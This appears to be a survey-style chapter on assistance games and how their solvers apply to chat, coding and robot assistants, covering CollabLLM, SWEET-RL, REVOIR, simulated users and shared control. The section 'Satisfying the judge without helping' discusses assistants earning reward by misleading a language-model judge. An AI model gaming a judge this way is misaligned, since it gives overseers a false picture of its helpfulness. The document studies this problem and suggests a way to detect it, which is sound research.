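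A human model can predict corrections badly and still have a good cross-entropy, because corrections are rare and cross-entropy averages over all actions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found a similar problem with clones of human Hanabi players. A clone trained on 1,700 games played cards that no one had given a hint about, as people do, but not in the same situations. Cloning worked where the data were dense. The 18 MBAG games contain very few corrections to learn from.

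### People who change with the assistant

The recordings of people being helped also show only how they behave with a human expert, not with AssistanceZero, which makes different mistakes. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues saw people learn during a game to keep out of the way of agents that stuck to one route. Their cloned models of people could not learn during a game, so an agent trained with one could not learn to take advantage of people adapting to it.

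Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current agent from time to time and retraining the human model on the new games. Suh and colleagues recommend something similar for chat assistants.

A designer can also train an assistant with several human models at once. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies how closely piKL follows its clone to produce players of different skill levels, then trains an agent to work with all of them. In MBAG, this would mean drawing c from a range of values for each training game, so that the assistant trains with both slow and fast builders.

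## Applying the solvers to language-model and robot assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games could also be used to train chat assistants. People who use a chat assistant can say what they want, unlike players in MBAG, but their requests usually leave something out, so part of the goal stays hidden.

### A chat as an assistance game

They outline the idea as future work and report no experiments with it. The game would have these parts:

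- the actions are messages, which the user and the assistant send in turn;
- the state is the conversation so far;
- the goal is a written description of a task, which the assistant cannot see;
- the human model is a language model with instructions to act as someone who has that task, possibly fine-tuned on real chats;
- the reward comes from another language model, which judges at the end whether the task is complete.

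For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of hidden test cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect two advantages over RLHF. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the reward depends on the whole conversation. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge compares the result with the task description.

The reduction to an assistance POMDP used in Minecraft also applies to language-model assistants. Once the designer has chosen a fixed model of the user, the simulated user's messages are observations. The goal of every training conversation is also available in simulation, so a network can learn to predict it. Three features that made tree search practical in MBAG are harder to reproduce.

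First, AssistanceZero's policy head covers every possible action, about 12,000 in MBAG. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible 50-token messages, so a search could compare only a few candidates that a language model proposes.

Second, MBAG has an exact simulator, and every block earns an exact reward as soon as the plan is known. The state of a chat is even easier to update, by adding the latest message, but simulating one more exchange means generating two whole messages. The reward for a chat comes only once, at the end, from a judge that may be wrong.

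Third, AssistanceZero predicts the plan one block at a time, which works because the reward is a sum over blocks. Suppose a program passes each of ten hidden tests with probability 0.9. If the failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.35. If all ten tests depend on the same uncertain detail, the probability is 0.9. Separate predictions for each test are the same in both cases, so they are enough if the reward is the share of tests passed, but not if the program must pass them all.

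### Rewards from simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters to work with a simulated user. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to play someone who wants a particular article, program or solution to a maths problem. To score a response m, given the conversation h and the hidden goal g, the method simulates how the conversation might continue and averages the results:

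$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\big].$$

The first term compares the final result with a reference solution, the second penalizes long conversations, and the third is a judge model's score for qualities such as interactivity. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response is a complete program with steps she did not ask for, and another is a question about what she needs. Both score 0 on the task reward alone, because the program is wrong and the question is not yet an answer. Simulating two further turns gives the question a much higher score, because asking it leads to a correct program.

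The table gives results with simulated users for the untrained model, the same model told to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on fresh conversations. DPO raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse one.

| Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the goal | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
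| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Coding: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Coding: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that, in a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people took 10.4 per cent less time. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

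A separate test shows the same weakness. After training, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but also on 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

CollabLLM approximates an assistance POMDP. The simulated user follows a fixed policy, the assistant cannot see her goal, and training favors responses that help later. But the method looks only a few turns ahead, and the judge's term also rewards interaction that brings the user no closer to her goal. This may be one reason for the unnecessary questions.

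### A critic that can see the goal

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a set of tasks for assistants. In its programming tasks, the assistant receives a short description of a Python function and can question a simulated collaborator for up to ten rounds. The collaborator is a larger language model that can see the reference program and explains details without writing code. The reward is 1 if the assistant's function passes all ten hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, so it is effectively an assistance POMDP, though they don't call it one.

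Their algorithm, SWEET-RL, tackles the problem of working out which actions earned the reward, which PPO also had in MBAG. It trains a second model, called a critic, to score each message. The critic can read the reference program and learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. The assistant, which can't see the program, then learns from the critic's ranking of 16 candidate messages at each turn.

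Training with a critic that could see the reference program raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate from 22.4 to 40.4 per cent, equal to GPT-4o's. The rate was 31.2 per cent when the critic could not see the program, and 34.4 per cent with a method that compared whole conversations without a critic. All these tests used simulated collaborators.

SWEET-RL approximates a solution to the assistance POMDP, but its use of rankings can introduce an error. Suppose an immediate answer is right for 60 per cent of the possible goals, while asking a question first succeeds 90 per cent of the time whatever the goal, so asking is better. A critic that is given the goal ranks the immediate answer first whenever it is right. The immediate answer therefore wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and training favors guessing. Averaging the critic's scores across goals would avoid this. The error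 is probably small in ColBench, where the untrained model succeeds only 6.9 per cent of the time if it has to answer immediately.

### Planning during the conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. It defines a conversational assistance game, fixes a model of the user, and approximates the resulting assistance POMDP during the conversation. The system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose a few possible intentions and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to estimate whether asking a question or acting is worth more.

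Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. The right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9 and answering immediately 0.5. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and this reduces the reward by only 0.05, answering immediately is worth

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.975,$$

so the assistant should not ask. QMDP would not ask in either case.

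REVOIR evaluates questions only one step ahead. If the right answer depends on whether two facts agree, learning just one of them leaves the odds of each answer unchanged, so REVOIR assigns no value to asking about either.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated household where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Updating the belief about each preference separately helped considerably, much as predicting each block separately works in MBAG. They have not tested REVOIR with real users.

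### Simulated users who are too easy to help

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that researchers rely on simulated users because reinforcement learning can require many trial conversations, each of which would take up a person's time.

The experiment by Suh and colleagues comes closest to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. It takes hidden intentions from real chats, and its judges know the intention while the assistant does not, so the setup approximates an assistance POMDP. The assistant is trained with model-free reinforcement learning, without a goal predictor or tree search. As the previous section described, training with a user model fine-tuned on human messages made the assistant better for real people, while training with a role-playing user did not.

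Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing users' predictable, cooperative replies. Real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated, and an assistant that never encountered such behavior in training handles it badly. In tests of two assistants with the fine-tuned user, the one trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on. On a benchmark of real requests, the difference was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

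CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, yet people preferred its trained model to the untrained one. The two studies used similar writing tasks but differed in the model they trained, the reward and how people gave ratings. A role-playing user can therefore be good enough in some setups, but the results do not show which difference mattered.

In ColBench, the simulated collaborator has an exact target program. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may have only a general idea of what they want. An assistant trained with this simulator could learn to ask detailed questions that real users cannot answer.

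*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) uses a design that could expose differences between real and simulated users. Each person chooses an item from their own Amazon purchases as the hidden goal, and the experimenters then create a simulated user with the same goal. They assign 25 people to each of three assistants. Because the goals match, a difference in an assistant's results between real and simulated users is more likely to come from how the users behave.

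### Satisfying the judge without helping

In the proposed game, the assistant gets no reward for misleading the user if the judge notices the failure, but it can still gain reward by misleading the judge. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this weakness when they used a language model as a judge to choose between candidate messages. Even when the judge was given the reference program, a message's length and format easily distracted it, and choosing messages this way improved success only a little.

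Suh and colleagues guarded against the problem by using different judges for training and for their benchmark. Their training scores could still mislead. With the role-playing user, the judges' scores rose sharply, but people saw no improvement. The judges probably don't fully explain this gap, because training with the same judges produced a better assistant when the simulated user was more realistic.

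The evidence from CollabLLM is also mixed. For documents, judged interactivity doubled while similarity to the goal rose by only 14 per cent. Since interactivity was part of the training reward, its rise is weak evidence that the assistant became more helpful. But 63.8 per cent of human users found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6 per cent for the untrained model.

None of these experiments isolates the judge's effect. An experiment could do so by keeping the simulated user fixed and having people rate the assistant at several points during training. If the judge's scores kept rising after people's ratings had levelled off or fallen, the assistant would probably be exploiting the judge. Hidden tests are harder to satisfy with style alone than a judge is, but a faulty program can still pass ten tests, and many tasks have no tests.

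### Robots that share control

A robot's movements are continuous, so a planner cannot list them either. One way to simplify the problem is to learn only how much help to give. BRACE, the system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, executes

$$a = (1-\gamma)\,a_{\text{human}} + \gamma\,a_{\text{expert}},$$

where γ is now the share of control that goes to an expert policy. PPO learns to set γ from the situation and the belief about the person's goal, using simulated human inputs. This approximates an assistance POMDP in which the assistant's only choice is the amount of help. The paper reports a 6.3 per cent higher success rate and 41 per cent greater path efficiency than earlier methods.

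Its first theorem, that the best amount of help γ always falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, is false under the stated assumptions. Suppose the best γ is 0.2 for grasping a large glass and 0.8 for a small pill bottle, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. When the two goals are equally likely, the best γ is 0.5. If the robot becomes certain that the person wants the glass, the best γ falls to 0.2 even though uncertainty has also fallen.

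Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, blend control in a similar way to teach people to fly racing drones. They stress that coaching is not an assistance game, because the learner wants to fly well now, while the coach's reward is how well she will later fly alone. The hidden quantity is her skill, which changes with practice. They turn the game into a POMDP by fixing a model of how learners act and improve.

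The resulting problem has the form of an assistance POMDP, since the learner's own reward no longer matters once her policy is fixed. But the coach sees her skill directly during PPO training and uses an estimate only when it works with real people, so training does not reward it for testing her to learn how good she is. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of practice with this coach reduced lap times by 27.9 per cent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent for two other coaching methods.

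The Assistax benchmark also only resembles an assistance game. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that scratches, feeds or washes a person, brushes her teeth, or moves her weak arm. The robot and the simulated person share a reward, which can include her preferences for force, speed and steady contact. The robot does not know in advance how its partner will behave, but both players can observe those preferences. Hiding the preferences from the robot would turn the benchmark into an assistance game.

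For each task, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people with different preferences, disabilities and habits. Robots did worse with partners who had new combinations of preferences, but the gap was much smaller when the training and test partners were similar. The simulated people learned through reinforcement learning, so the benchmark does not measure how well the robots would work with real patients.

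Other robot studies test goal inference with people. In *Assistron* (2026), a robot helps rearrange objects to match a picture that only the user can see, inferring the user's intentions from speech and joystick movements. Users spent half as much time actively controlling it as they did with a joystick alone. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 12 people shared control of a robot arm. The system tracks possible goals with a particle filter, and it inferred people's goals more accurately than an earlier system, CASPER. Both robots must help without knowing the user's goal, as in an assistance POMDP, but these comparisons do not measure how close their behavior comes to a best response.
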